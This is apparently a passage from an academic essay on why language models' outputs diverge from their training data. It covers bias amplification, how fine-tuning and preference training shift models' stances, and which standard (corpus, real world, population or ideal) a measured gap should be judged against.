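A model can show a tendency more strongly than its training data does even if nobody has tried to change it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured this in programs that label what is happening in a photograph and who is doing it. Their bias score is the share of an activity's images that show a given gender:

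b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

Here c(o, g) is the number of images in which activity o goes with gender g, and the sum runs over both genders. In the training images, women made up 66 per cent of the people cooking. When the trained program labelled new images, it put the figure at 84 per cent, so it had amplified the association by 0.18. For the average, Zhao and colleagues took the more common gender for each activity and computed

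mean amplification = (1 / |O|) × Σ [b̃(o, g) − b*(o, g)]

where b* is the share in the training data, b̃ is the share in the program's labels and |O| is the number of activities. The result was 0.050 for activities and 0.036 for objects in a second image collection. Strong associations grew most. For activities in which one gender made up more than 70 per cent of the training images, the average was 0.072. But the amplification was far from universal, since it appeared in only 45.75 per cent of activities.

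Zhao and colleagues point out that a simple classifier can minimize its mistakes by always giving the more common label. Suppose that women make up 66 per cent of the people in photographs that show someone cooking with their face hidden. A program that always guesses "woman" will be right 66 per cent of the time. If it guessed "woman" 66 per cent of the time and "man" otherwise, it would be right only 55 per cent of the time (0.66² + 0.34²). Training for accuracy therefore rewards the program for labelling all the unclear cases as women, even though nobody intended that exaggeration. Pretraining a language model creates less of this pressure, because the model does best when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text, but the problem can return when the model has to pick a word.

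Technical choices affect the amount of amplification. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) reports experiments on image classifiers in which amplification varied with the model's capacity (roughly, how complicated a pattern it can learn) and the size of the training set. As the training set shrank, amplification rose, then fell when very few images remained. A developer who builds a larger version of a model could therefore alter the gap without changing the data or thinking about values.

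Sometimes the auditor's comparison creates most of the apparent amplification. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from short descriptions, together with the captioned images on which its developers trained it. For 62 occupations, they generated images from prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They compared the percentage of women in these, G, with the percentage in training images whose captions mention the occupation, T:

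amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

If women appear in 25 per cent of the training images of engineers and 10 per cent of the generated ones, the two sets are 25 and 40 points from an even split, so amplification is 15 points. The formula only works when both sets lean towards the same gender. A change from 30 per cent women to 70 would count as zero, because both are 20 points from an even split. Seshadri and colleagues therefore excluded occupations in which the direction changed.

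Amplification averaged 12.57 points. But the training captions often mentioned a person's gender, particularly when it was unusual for the job, whereas the prompts never did. Captions mentioned gender for 68 per cent of the female mechanics and only 30 per cent of the male ones. When Seshadri and colleagues compared the generated images only with training images whose captions don't mention gender, the average fell to 8.66 points. When they also picked the captions most similar to the prompts, it fell to 4.35. Similarity matters because the same word can have different meanings in captions and prompts. Captions containing "president" included the heads of companies and sports teams, while the program mostly produced images of national leaders when prompted for "a president". When they used the training captions themselves as prompts, the average dropped to 0.68 points, though it was still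 2.05 for captions that don't mention gender.

Audits of text can go wrong in the same way. A corpus contains many phrases like "the female carpenter", but a test prompt usually leaves the carpenter's gender open. Thaler and colleagues found that women appeared even less often in the output of OLMo 7B's base model than in its corpus, and this mismatch may account for part of the difference. A fairer comparison would use only corpus passages that introduce a worker without first stating the person's gender.

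### Changing the data and retraining

To show that some data caused a stance, researchers have to change the data, train again and compare the results. Most can't afford to repeat a full pretraining run, so they usually start from an existing model. Xu and colleagues mention studies that continue a model's pretraining on chosen text. These studies can show that the added text caused a change, but text added at the end may not affect a model the same way as text that was there from the start.

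Bhatia and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on post-training. They took base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and fine-tuned each on either WildChat, a public dataset of real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a public dataset of machine-written tasks with answers. At regular intervals during training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o labelled the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two team members checked 100 of these labels and agreed with 92 per cent.

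The choice of training dataset had a large effect on the model's stance. On immigration, training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and the shift was nearly complete after 9 per cent of the training steps. Training on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These changes match the stances in the datasets, since 72.3 per cent of the relevant WildChat texts were neutral and 67 per cent of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers mainly use both datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, so the changes in stance were a side effect.

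WildChat's neutrality probably comes from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. OpenAI may well have intended that as a correction. A developer who fine-tunes a model on WildChat to make it a helpful assistant would also make it neutral, without having chosen to.

According to Bhatia and colleagues, preference training on two popular datasets hardly changed the models' values. The preferred and rejected answers in those datasets mostly differ in style or length and take similar stances, so they give the model little to learn from. "Hardly" is a bit strong for climate change, where support rose by 0.20 with one training algorithm and by 0.27 with another. Both increases are larger than Alpaca's effect on the models' views on immigration.

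The team then built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supports a position and the other opposes it. In one set of runs they marked the supportive answers as preferred, and in another they swapped the labels. For a given algorithm, any difference between the two sets must come from the labels or from chance. With direct preference optimization, support for immigration rose by 0.53 when the labels favoured it. When the labels favoured opposition, which the fine-tuned model rarely expressed, the model moved only part of the way. With proximal policy optimization, an older algorithm that penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point, the stances barely changed under either set of labels. A developer could therefore have people label thousands of answers to correct a stance and end up with a model whose stance has barely changed.

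Ceron and colleagues found the political direction already present in Olmo 3's base model, while Bhatia and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning largely sets a model's values. The studies measured different things, which may be why their results seem to conflict. Fine-tuning could change how often a model takes a side without changing which side it usually takes. For example, if a model goes from 40 per cent supportive of a policy and 20 per cent opposed to 20 per cent supportive and 10 per cent opposed, it has become much more neutral but still supports the policy twice as often as it opposes it. Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples also lean the same way as its pretraining text, so results from it can't show what happens when the two conflict, and Bhatia and colleagues didn't examine pretraining.

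### System instructions and sampling settings

A system instruction is the easiest cause to interpret because somebody wrote it in plain words. If the instruction is not to take sides on contested political questions, the resulting neutrality is a correction the developer intended. But an instruction can also have effects its writer didn't foresee. For example, an instruction to use a warm, agreeable tone might make the model agree with more of the statements in an auditor's questionnaire. The instruction doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone who can remove it can check its effect by asking the same questions without it.

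Sampling is the step that turns the model's probabilities into actual words. Its main setting is the temperature, T, which makes the likelier words more likely still when it is below 1. For a choice between two words with probabilities p and q, the chance of picking the first is

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + q^(1/T))

Sampling at a temperature below 1 can amplify the proportions in a model's corpus, even if the model has learned them perfectly. Suppose a model gives "she" a probability of 0.7 and "he" 0.3 after a sentence about a nurse, exactly as in its corpus. At a temperature of 1, it writes "she" 70 per cent of the time. At 0.5, the figure is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84 per cent, and at 0 it writes "she" every time. Xu and colleagues and Ceron and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 1, but Bhatia and colleagues used 0.7, so some of the one-sidedness in the last study's answers could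 come from sampling.

The procedure used to draw text from a model can affect how closely that text matches the training text. In *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) used two procedures to draw 5,000 sentences each from BERT, a model that fills in missing words instead of writing from left to right. They ranked the words by how often they appeared, and the rank correlation with the training text was 0.75 for one procedure and 0.48 for the other. The experiment measured word frequencies, not values, and current assistants produce text differently, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

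### Comparisons an auditor can run

When a developer publishes the data, the base model and the checkpoints, an auditor can test each possible cause separately.

| Comparison | Cause it tests |
| --- | --- |
| Documents that a filter keeps and those it removes | Filtering |
| Finished corpus and base model, using similar passages and prompts | Learning itself |
| Checkpoints before and after the late part of pretraining | Text added late, including any instructions |
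| Base model and fine-tuned model | Example answers |
| Two models fine-tuned with and without a suspect group of examples | That group of examples |
| Two models trained on the same answer pairs with the labels swapped | Preference judgements |
| One model with and without its system instruction | System instruction |
| One model at several temperatures | Sampling |

In the earlier welfare-state example, the corpus scores 0.5 and the finished model scores 0.1. If the base model scored 0.45, the fine-tuned model 0.15 and the model after preference training 0.1, three quarters of the gap would have appeared during fine-tuning. The auditor would then remove the fine-tuning examples about welfare, taxes and public services and fine-tune the base model again. If the score stays near 0.45, those examples produced the shift, and the developer's notes on why the team included them would be the best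 evidence of whether anyone intended it. If the score still drops to 0.15, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in a general caution that the model learned from answers on other subjects.

Such a breakdown isn't exact, because the stages affect one another. In the experiment with swapped labels, the effect of preference training depended on the stances that fine-tuning had already given the model. Base models are also hard to measure, because they often fail to follow a questionnaire's instructions. If erratic answers keep a base model's score near zero, fine-tuning will seem to create a stance when it has only taught the model to answer clearly. Asking every checkpoint to continue the same unfinished article would reduce this problem.

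Many models are only partly open. Bhatia and colleagues could retrain Llama 3 and Qwen 3 from their base models without the original pretraining text. An auditor can therefore measure what post-training adds, but any stance already in the base model remains hard to explain. Pythia has an open corpus but no post-trained version to compare.

Outsiders can't examine the training stages of a closed model such as GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues note that some commercial developers don't even disclose the size or sources of their training data. An auditor can still vary the instructions and, where the service allows it, the temperature, and can repeat the questions when a new version comes out. If the gap changes suddenly between two versions, the auditor may find a reason in the developer's published guidelines or release notes. The auditor can also train an open model on the kind of data that might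 have caused the gap. If a similar gap appears, that explanation is possible, but the closed model's gap may have a different cause.

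## Choosing the standard to judge the gap by

Even after measuring a gap and tracing it to a training stage, an auditor has to say what the model should have matched before calling the gap a defect. Researchers use four standards: the corpus, the world it describes, the opinions of a population, and a stated ideal.

If the corpus is the standard, any departure from it counts as an error. If the world is the standard, facts such as labour statistics or medical evidence take priority over the text. If a population's opinions are the standard, the model should express views in the same proportions as that population holds them. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) compares models with human answers to the World Values Survey, but only to describe where each model stands, and it leaves what ought to change to public deliberation. The standard can also be a stated ideal, a target that somebody has chosen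 and written down, such as equal numbers of men and women in stories about work, or no side-taking on contested political questions.

### One share of women, three verdicts

Suppose 15 per cent of the surgeons in a model's training text are women, compared with 30 per cent in the workforce of the country where most of the text comes from. The developer's ideal is equal representation, so its target is 50 per cent. When users ask the model for stories about surgeons, 30 per cent of the surgeons are women.

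| Reference standard | Women among surgeons | Model's output (30%) compared with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corpus | 15% | 15 points above |
| Workforce | 30% | The same |
| Equal representation | 50% | 20 points below |

The model's share of women is 30 per cent, which is double the 15 per cent in its corpus, equal to the real-world share and below the ideal of 50 per cent. Auditors using different standards could correctly report that the model doubles the share of women, that it is accurate, or that it writes too few women. The developer can't fix this with more training, because no single share can match all three standards.

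The table leaves out a population's opinions because these could mean either the share of surgeons people think are women or the share they would like to see in stories. Chen and colleagues used something like the first when they compared their ten models with ratings of how male or female people perceive each job to be, as well as with American labour statistics. Averaged over the 106 occupations, every model wrote a smaller share of men than either benchmark. The gap therefore has the same direction by both standards, though its size may differ.

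A model can also match the world by coincidence. Suppose post-training multiplied the odds of a female character by the same factor in every occupation. Raising the share of women among surgeons from 15 to 30 per cent means raising the odds from 0.18 to 0.43, a factor of about 2.4. In an occupation where women are 60 per cent of both the corpus and the workforce, the same factor would raise the odds from 1.5 to 3.6, or 78 per cent. The model would match the workforce for surgeons but overstate the share of women in the other occupation by 18 points.

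Gadhia and colleagues found a somewhat similar pattern in Olmo 3. Female characters became more common, but the base model's stereotypes remained, so secretaries were still far more likely to be women than carpenters were. For all but the most male-dominated of the 15 jobs, the model wrote women more often than their share of the American workforce, and each step of post-training widened the gap. An auditor should therefore check many occupations before concluding that a model's output matches the real workforce.

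The auditor also has to decide which real-world population to use as the target. Gadhia and colleagues matched "scientist" to an official category that covers the life, physical and social sciences together. A narrower category, another country or another year would give a different target.

A gap measured in percentage points can also mislead, because the same gap matters more for a small group. A nine-point drop leaves a group that started at 60 per cent in the majority, but it removes three quarters of a group that started at 12 per cent. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compares workers invented by language models with American labour statistics for 41 occupations. Women were modestly over-represented on average, while White and Black workers were both under-represented. The shortfall for Black workers was nine points, which almost removed them from many occupations because their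 share of the workforce was already small.

### When the statement is about what should happen

The share of women among surgeons is a fact that someone can look up, but the statement "Hospitals should reserve some surgical training places for women" expresses an agenda. Suppose, again using invented numbers, that 30 per cent of the corpus documents that take a side agree with the statement, compared with 45 per cent of people in a national survey and 60 per cent of the model's answers.

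The model is 30 points too supportive when judged against the corpus and 15 points too supportive when judged against the public. There is no comparable workforce figure. The facts that bear on the question include how many surgeons are women now, whether reserved places would change that, and whether patients would do better or worse. But two people could accept the same evidence and still disagree, because one thinks a hospital must ignore an applicant's sex and the other thinks it should make up for having excluded women in the past. The survey result is also a fact, but it only measures how many people agree, and a majority can be wrong.

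A developer has to choose whether to judge the model's values against the corpus, a population or an ideal, and this is a moral choice even if the developer picks the corpus. A developer who picks a population must also decide whose opinions count, because surgeons, patients and the model's users in other countries might all give different answers.

The ideal has to be chosen just as carefully. Someone who rejects reserved places on principle would want the model to agree 0 per cent of the time, while a supporter on principle would want 100. A developer who wants an assistant that doesn't take sides should measure how often the model declines to take one, rather than aim for 50 per cent agreement, because a model can reach 50 while taking a side every time.

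Sometimes one question about a situation should be judged against the world as it is, and another question about the same situation against an ideal. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) wrote 697 scenarios in which two people have identical qualifications but differ in characteristics such as race, gender or class. They asked six models who was likely to get the better outcome, and separately who should get it. A model's score is the share of "should" questions in which it treated the two people equally, minus the share of "likely" questions in which it did so. A high score means that the model describes unequal treatment but recommends equal treatment.

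Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.55. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored −0.14, largely because it treated the two people as equals even when asked for a prediction. Some of the "should" questions told the models to pick one person, which lowers the score. Without that instruction, GPT-5.5 scored 0.02. If employers do discriminate, treating the two people as equals is inaccurate as a prediction, although it would satisfy the ideal as a recommendation. The score doesn't measure whether the predictions are accurate, so a high value shows only that a model responds to the difference between the questions.

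Bhargava and colleagues also say their ideal is contested. They count equal treatment as the right recommendation, but a supporter of affirmative action might want the model to prefer the disadvantaged person when qualifications are equal.

### An early attempt to score both standards

Touileb and colleagues scored ten language models against both the workforce and an ideal. The models, four Norwegian, four English and two French, are of the older kind that fills in missing words. The team wrote sentences in which someone has a particular occupation, hid the word that showed the person's gender, and recorded the probabilities each model gave to words such as "she", "the uncle" and "the daughters". They used 28 gendered words and six verb phrases in each language, and averaged the results into one split between men and women for each occupation.

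The normative score is the percentage of occupations for which the model's gender split is roughly even (45 to 55 per cent each). The descriptive score is the percentage of occupations that the model puts in the same class as census data do: mostly female (over 55 per cent women), mostly male (over 55 per cent men) or balanced. The team scored the English models against both British and American data.

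Normative scores ranged from 0 to 18.55 per cent and descriptive scores from 34.10 to 48.88 per cent. The table shows some of them, and its last column gives the part of the descriptive score that comes from mostly female occupations.

| Model | Census | Normative score | Descriptive score | From mostly female occupations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT large | United States | 12.46 | 48.88 | 40.09 |
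| BERT large | United Kingdom | 13.73 | 40.43 | 31.63 |
| RoBERTa large | United States | 0.31 | 42.81 | 42.81 |
| RoBERTa large | United Kingdom | 0.00 | 34.56 | 34.56 |
| NB-BERT | Norway | 18.55 | 36.50 | 23.68 |
| BARThez | France | 6.45 | 37.08 | 0.00 |

Touileb and colleagues call most of the descriptive scores adequate, which seems generous. RoBERTa matches the census only on mostly female occupations. A model that treated practically every job as women's work would also be right about those occupations and wrong about the rest. The smaller version of BERT scored 43.29 on the American data, only half a point more than RoBERTa. So a model can score in the low forties with almost no information about who does which job.

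The classes also hide large differences between models. In the surgeon example, 30 per cent of the workforce are women, so the occupation counts as mostly male. A model that wrote 30 per cent of surgeons as women would match the census class, and so would a model that wrote 2 per cent. The corpus's 15 per cent falls in the same class, so the descriptive score couldn't distinguish a model that mirrors its corpus from one that mirrors the workforce. The normative score has the same weakness, since 44 per cent women and 2 per cent both count as failures. Near a boundary, the classes instead exaggerate small differences. If the census figure is 54 per cent and the model's is 56, the model is off by only two points but gets no credit.

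Reporting the average distance from each standard, in points and with its direction, would avoid most of this, but researchers would still have to pick a country. BERT large's descriptive score is eight points higher against the American census than against the British one. Touileb and colleagues also didn't measure the models' training text, so their scores can't show whether RoBERTa learned its lean toward women from that text.

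### Black sheep and green bananas

Judging the gap by the corpus can give a different result from judging it by the world, because people don't write down what everyone already knows. Most sheep are white, yet English speakers write "black sheep" far more often than "white sheep", partly because "black sheep" is an idiom and partly because readers assume a sheep is white unless told otherwise. Someone who knew sheep only from text might well conclude that most of them are black.

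Researchers call this reporting bias. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) attributes it to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that people in conversation say as much as the listener needs and no more. News also favours dramatic events. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives the example of plane crashes, which news text mentions far more often than motorcycle crashes, even though motorcycle crashes may well be more common. People who depend on language for a fact can be misled too. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), blind people's beliefs about the usual colours of animals fit the inadequate information in what sighted people say.

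A model that mirrored its corpus perfectly would copy this distortion, so a gap between model and corpus can be an improvement. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested this with colours. In Google's collection of digitized books, "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana". The team asked models for the typical colours of 521 objects that people had already judged. For the 198 objects with one typical colour, picking the colour that most often came before the object's name in the books was right 43.9 per cent of the time. Given five worked examples, the largest GPT-3 model was right 82.3 per cent of the time and Google's largest PaLM model 80.8 per cent.

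Among the three PaLM models, the bigger ones also matched the book counts less closely and human judgements more closely. From the smallest to the largest, the rank correlation with the counts fell from 0.61 to 0.57, and the correlation with human judgements rose from 0.51 to 0.63. Although nobody had corrected these models' beliefs about bananas, an auditor who used the book counts as the standard would have recorded a growing gap.

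The books are not the models' training text, though, and the counts cover only colour words right next to the object. A passage explaining that bananas turn yellow as they ripen would add nothing to the count for "yellow banana", but a model could learn from it. Liu and colleagues raise this possibility. So the large models may have departed from a crude summary of their corpus while following the corpus itself quite closely. The same could be true of the 15 per cent for surgeons, if the auditor got that figure by counting gendered words near "surgeon" and the corpus also contained articles giving the official statistics.

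Models don't always recover what writers leave out. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied models that work with images and captions. People writing captions rarely mention where things are relative to each other, how many there are, or what is absent. The team estimates that in LAION, a huge collection of captioned images from the web, only about 0.1 per cent of captions describe a spatial relation visible in the picture. More data and bigger models didn't make up for this, but training on captions from people who had been told to include such details did. A larger model may work out the colour of bananas from scattered hints, but only if its training data contains some.

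For jobs, reporting bias can work in either direction. Writers are more likely to mention a surgeon's gender when she is a woman, as caption writers did with female mechanics, which raises the count of women. But if most famous surgeons are men, news and biographies will lower that count. An auditor therefore can't assume that the true share of women is always higher or always lower than the text suggests.

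Reporting bias probably affects values as well. Few people write articles arguing that it is wrong to torture animals for fun, because hardly anyone disagrees, whereas thousands write about abortion. A corpus may therefore contain little explicit support for the values its writers share most widely. A model that always condemned such cruelty would seem to express the value far more strongly than its corpus does, but it might accurately reflect what the writers believed.

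### Statistical and moral deviation

*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) uses "bias" in the neutral sense of deviation from a standard, so there are as many kinds of bias as there are standards. An estimate is statistically biased if it deviates from a true quantity, such as the figure for a whole population, while a judgement is morally biased if it deviates from a moral norm. A system can be biased in one of these ways and not the other.

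Their example is a self-driving car trained only on Pittsburgh traffic. Its driving may fit Pittsburgh perfectly and still be biased relative to driving in the United States as a whole. By this definition, every gap between a model and its corpus is a statistical bias relative to the corpus, so calling the model biased against its corpus adds nothing to the measurement of the gap.

Statistics can still provide a clue to moral problems. Danks and London note that women were 7.8 per cent of aerospace engineers and 97 per cent of speech and language pathologists. Both figures are far from women's share of the population. The low figure might be stronger evidence of discrimination, because employers have a history of discriminating against women and not against men. But calling either figure unjust requires a moral standard and more facts about how people enter the profession.

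Danks and London also argue that developers may sometimes want a statistical bias. Suppose a program will help to allocate healthcare, and the present allocation is unjust. A program trained on accurate records would help to preserve the injustice. The developer might instead train it on data that shows the allocation patients ought to get, making the program statistically biased so that it is morally unbiased. The surgeon model would be a similar case if its developer had added stories about women to reach the 50 per cent target. An auditor could then fault the developer for choosing the wrong ideal, or for falling 20 points short of it, but not merely for departing from the corpus.

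Likewise, agreement with the corpus doesn't make a model morally acceptable. *Justice After Identity* (2026) notes that a model may accurately reproduce an association that is both common and harmful.

Many tests of bias don't make their standard clear. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) sorts tests from 37 papers by whether they check facts, express a value, or only measure an association. One of these tests, CrowS-Pairs, checks whether a model finds it more likely that "John" or "Shaniqua" ran into an old football friend. It is unclear whether a preference for "John" is supposed to be wrong or just reflects who plays football. The paper advises test designers to state any value their test expresses.

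Stating the value may not be enough. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, a philosophical paper that opposes imposing egalitarian accounts of algorithmic bias, argues that people who call an algorithm biased are often making moral demands on others, such as changing it or compensating those it harmed. Such demands need a public justification, which is usually taken to mean reasons that people with different moral views could accept. This is a serious problem for the 50 per cent target, since plenty of reasonable people don't think that stories about surgeons should have equal numbers of men and women. But a developer can't avoid the problem by leaving the model at 15 per cent, because users never agreed to that standard either.

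### Whether data show people as they are

Some disagreements about a gap come from different beliefs about what the data record. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) analyses this for decisions such as college admissions. It separates the qualities a college would like to judge, such as ability, from what the college can observe, such as test scores. Nobody can see the qualities directly, so the college has to assume something about them.

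One possible assumption is "what you see is what you get". It means that differences between people in the data are close to their real differences:

|d(p, q) − d̂(p̂, q̂)| ≤ ε

Here d(p, q) is how much applicants p and q really differ in the relevant qualities, d̂(p̂, q̂) is how much they differ in the data, and ε is a small number. If this holds, the college can be fair by treating applicants with similar scores similarly.

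The other assumption is "we're all equal", meaning that groups such as men and women have nearly the same distribution of the relevant qualities. Any large difference between the groups' scores must then come from how the scores are produced, such as test questions that work differently for Black students. The college can avoid discrimination by giving the groups similar outcomes if this assumption is true, but if it is false, that policy discriminates against members of the group that is stronger on those qualities.

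Friedler and colleagues don't discuss language models, but their distinction applies twice in the surgeon example. The first question is whether the corpus reflects the workforce. Labour statistics show that it doesn't, since women are 30 per cent of surgeons but only 15 per cent of those in the corpus, so here what you see is not what you get. The second question is whether the workforce reflects women's ability and interest in surgery, and that can't be settled with a census. Someone who thinks it does will regard the model's 30 per cent as right and the 50 per cent target as a distortion. Someone who thinks men and women are equally able and interested will see the 30 per cent as the result of obstacles women have faced, and will think the model is repeating it.

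Friedler and colleagues point out that "we're all equal" can also mean that a decision-maker should treat groups as equal even if they differ, because the differences come from circumstances outside people's control. A developer who justifies a 50 per cent target by appealing to equality should say whether they mean that the groups are equal or that they should be treated as equal, because evidence about ability could refute only the first.

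Even so, the argument for equal outcomes is weaker for stories than for admissions, because a story about a male surgeon doesn't keep anyone out of medical school the way rejecting a capable woman does. Someone could believe that women are just as capable as men and still want realistic fiction to show the workforce as it is.

For political opinions, "what you see is what you get" would mean that each opinion appears in the text in proportion to how many people hold it. That is doubtful, because some people post every day and most hardly ever do. The assumption of equality is even harder to apply, since few people believe that all opinions are equally sound. A developer who wants a model to depart from the opinions in its corpus therefore needs a different argument from the one used to justify equal numbers of male and female surgeons.

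## When a model should reproduce its corpus

Sometimes the corpus is the right standard. A historian studying how writers portray surgeons needs a model that makes 15 per cent of them women, as the corpus does. A developer who trained the model to raise that share to 30 or 50 per cent would make it useless to her. Defenders of fidelity usually also claim that a model that mirrors its text will predict people better and contain more knowledge of the world.

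### Predicting what people do

Social scientists now use language models as stand-ins for human subjects, for instance to estimate, before running an experiment, how people would react to an offer. Such a model has to reproduce how people actually behave, including when they bluff or take revenge. Post-training could make it less accurate by rewarding answers that people approve of, since people don't always behave in ways they approve of.

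Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested this on 120 pairs of open models, each made up of a base model and a post-trained version from the same developer. The models had to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games. In the bargaining games, two players took turns proposing how to split a sum of money that lost value over time. In the persuasion games, a seller who earned money from every sale told a buyer in each of 20 rounds whether the product was good. In the negotiations, the players haggled over a price and could leave to trade with someone else. The remaining decisions came from ten-round versions of two other games: the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, and the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to make the same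 choice but disagree about which.

The models predicted people's decisions in these games rather than playing them. For each decision, the team gave a model the rules and the game so far, then read the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. If it gave "accept" a probability of 0.6 and "reject" 0.3, with the rest on irrelevant words, its predicted chance of acceptance was 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3), or 67 per cent. The team calculated the correlation between each model's predictions and what people had done, and recorded which model in each pair had the higher correlation. They excluded a pair from the comparison for a type of game if either model put less than 80 per cent of its probability on the possible answers, or if both correlations were below 0.3.

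| Decisions | Pairs in which the base model predicted better | Pairs in which the post-trained model predicted better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated classic games | 81 | 13 |
| All repeated games | 213 | 22 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won the repeated games 213 to 22. They received the prompts as plain text, while the post-trained models received them in a chat format. This difference doesn't explain the result, because base models still won about five to one when both used the same format. Among the OLMo pairs, they won 16 to 3. The 213-to-22 total somewhat overstates the evidence because models from the same developer resemble each other, but the advantage was consistent across all 23 model families.

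The result reversed when people made a single decision. The one-shot games came from a collection of 2,416, in which two players each choose between two options once, and the lotteries were 1,001 choices between two gambles. Post-trained models predicted both better. They also won the first round of the bargaining games, 61 to 32, before losing the later rounds 82 to 4. (They were ahead in the first round of persuasion and negotiation too, but by margins small enough to be chance.)

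Shapira and colleagues explain this with the Nash equilibrium, game theory's standard solution, in which no player can gain by changing their choice alone. In the one-shot games, people's choices correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62. The post-trained models' predictions correlated with it at 0.41 on average, against 0.28 for the base models. Post-training therefore moved the predictions towards the equilibrium, which helped because people who play once behave roughly as it predicts. In repeated games, people start to return favours and punish betrayals after a few rounds, and the equilibrium becomes a worse guide to their choices.

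A formula from earlier research shows how training on human ratings could cause the shift. If training rewards answers that people rate highly and penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, the best possible result is

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) × exp(r(x) / β)

Here π₀(x) is the base model's probability for answer x, r(x) is the reward for that answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a base model predicts that a player who has just been betrayed will retaliate 70 per cent of the time and cooperate 30 per cent. If cooperation earns a reward of 1, retaliation earns 0 and β is 1, cooperation gets a weight of 0.3 × 2.72, or 0.82, against 0.7 for retaliation, so the probability of cooperation rises to 54 per cent. With β at 0.5, it rises to 76 per cent, and anyone using the model to predict how betrayed players respond would mostly predict cooperation.

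The reversal refutes the simplest version of the fidelity argument, that staying close to the corpus always makes a model better at predicting people. Training that moved models away from the corpus sometimes improved their predictions. The reversal also makes it unlikely that post-training merely damaged the models, since damaged models should do worse at everything. However, textbooks discuss one-shot games at length, so post-training may have strengthened a pattern that was already in the corpus. A corpus contains both game theory and quarrels, and "reproducing the corpus" doesn't specify which of them the model should follow when it predicts a choice.

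The study by Shapira and colleagues is a limited test of fidelity. It compared models with people and didn't measure the models' training text. It scored the models by correlation, which ignores constant errors. The people in the repeated games were playing against language models, mostly without knowing it. A researcher who wants a stand-in for human subjects should therefore test both versions on human decisions of the same kind, and check the average error as well as the correlation.

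### Simulating survey respondents

The best-known statement of the fidelity argument is *Out of One, Many* (2023), by Argyle, Busby and colleagues. It proposes that a model needs "algorithmic fidelity" before it can stand in for survey respondents, meaning that it must reproduce how attitudes vary with people's backgrounds. The researcher gives the model a short description of a person, such as their age, religion and politics, and asks it to answer as that person would. With enough descriptions, the answers should approximate each group's opinions.

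Asking a model how each group would answer is a better idea than asking for its own opinion, because it could work even if the corpus over-represents some groups. Suppose young people wrote 80 per cent of a corpus, and 70 per cent of them support a policy, compared with 30 per cent of older people. Support in the corpus is 62 per cent, but if young people are only 40 per cent of the population, true support is 46 per cent. If the model has learned both groups' views correctly, a researcher can still get the right figure by weighting its answer for each group by that group's share of the census.

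The method fails if the people in a group who write differ from those who don't. If young people who post about politics support the policy more than other young people do, the 70 per cent figure is wrong, and census data can't correct it. A model can then reproduce its corpus accurately and still misrepresent the population. In Xu and colleagues' study of court cases, most models' answers agreed with public corpora and not with surveyed Americans, but the study measured the models' default answers, not their answers in the role of a particular person.

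Post-training creates a further problem, according to studies cited by Shapira and colleagues. Suh and colleagues (2025) found that, without examples, post-trained models were far worse than base models at predicting opinions. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) found that training on human feedback narrowed the range of opinions toward those of particular groups. *Large language models assume people are more rational than we really are* (2025) reports that models predict more rational behaviour than people show.

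Giving the model a description of a person may not undo this. In two of the repeated games, Shapira and colleagues told the models to play a role, such as a selfish, emotional or naive player. Base models still won at least 94 per cent of comparisons in each role. These roles were much cruder than a survey respondent's backstory, and the task was to predict moves in a game, so the result doesn't show that backstories fail. But it makes it risky to assume that a post-trained assistant will lose its learned behaviour when a researcher asks it to be someone else.

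### Models of the past

Some models are meant to express values that most people now reject. Researchers have begun to train models only on texts from before a certain date, to study how people might have reasoned without knowing what came next. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth say that their own family of such models, Ranke-4B, reproduces the beliefs and moral judgements of its period more reliably than models that depend on prompting. If one of these models expressed today's views on women's work or empire, its makers would treat that as a fault.

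Getting a modern model to imitate the past is cheaper than training one from scratch on period texts, but it works less well. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that giving a modern model examples of period prose wasn't enough to make it write in a consistent period style. Fine-tuning on old texts fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell the results from authentic writing. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (Fittschen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared small models trained from scratch on texts from one period with a modern model fine-tuned on the same texts. Both were tested on completing sentences with words used in senses that appeared only later. The modern model fine-tuned on texts from 1750 to 1820 ranked "pound" as the likeliest ending for a sentence about cars, a sense of the word that those texts can't contain, while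 the model trained from scratch ranked it as very unlikely.

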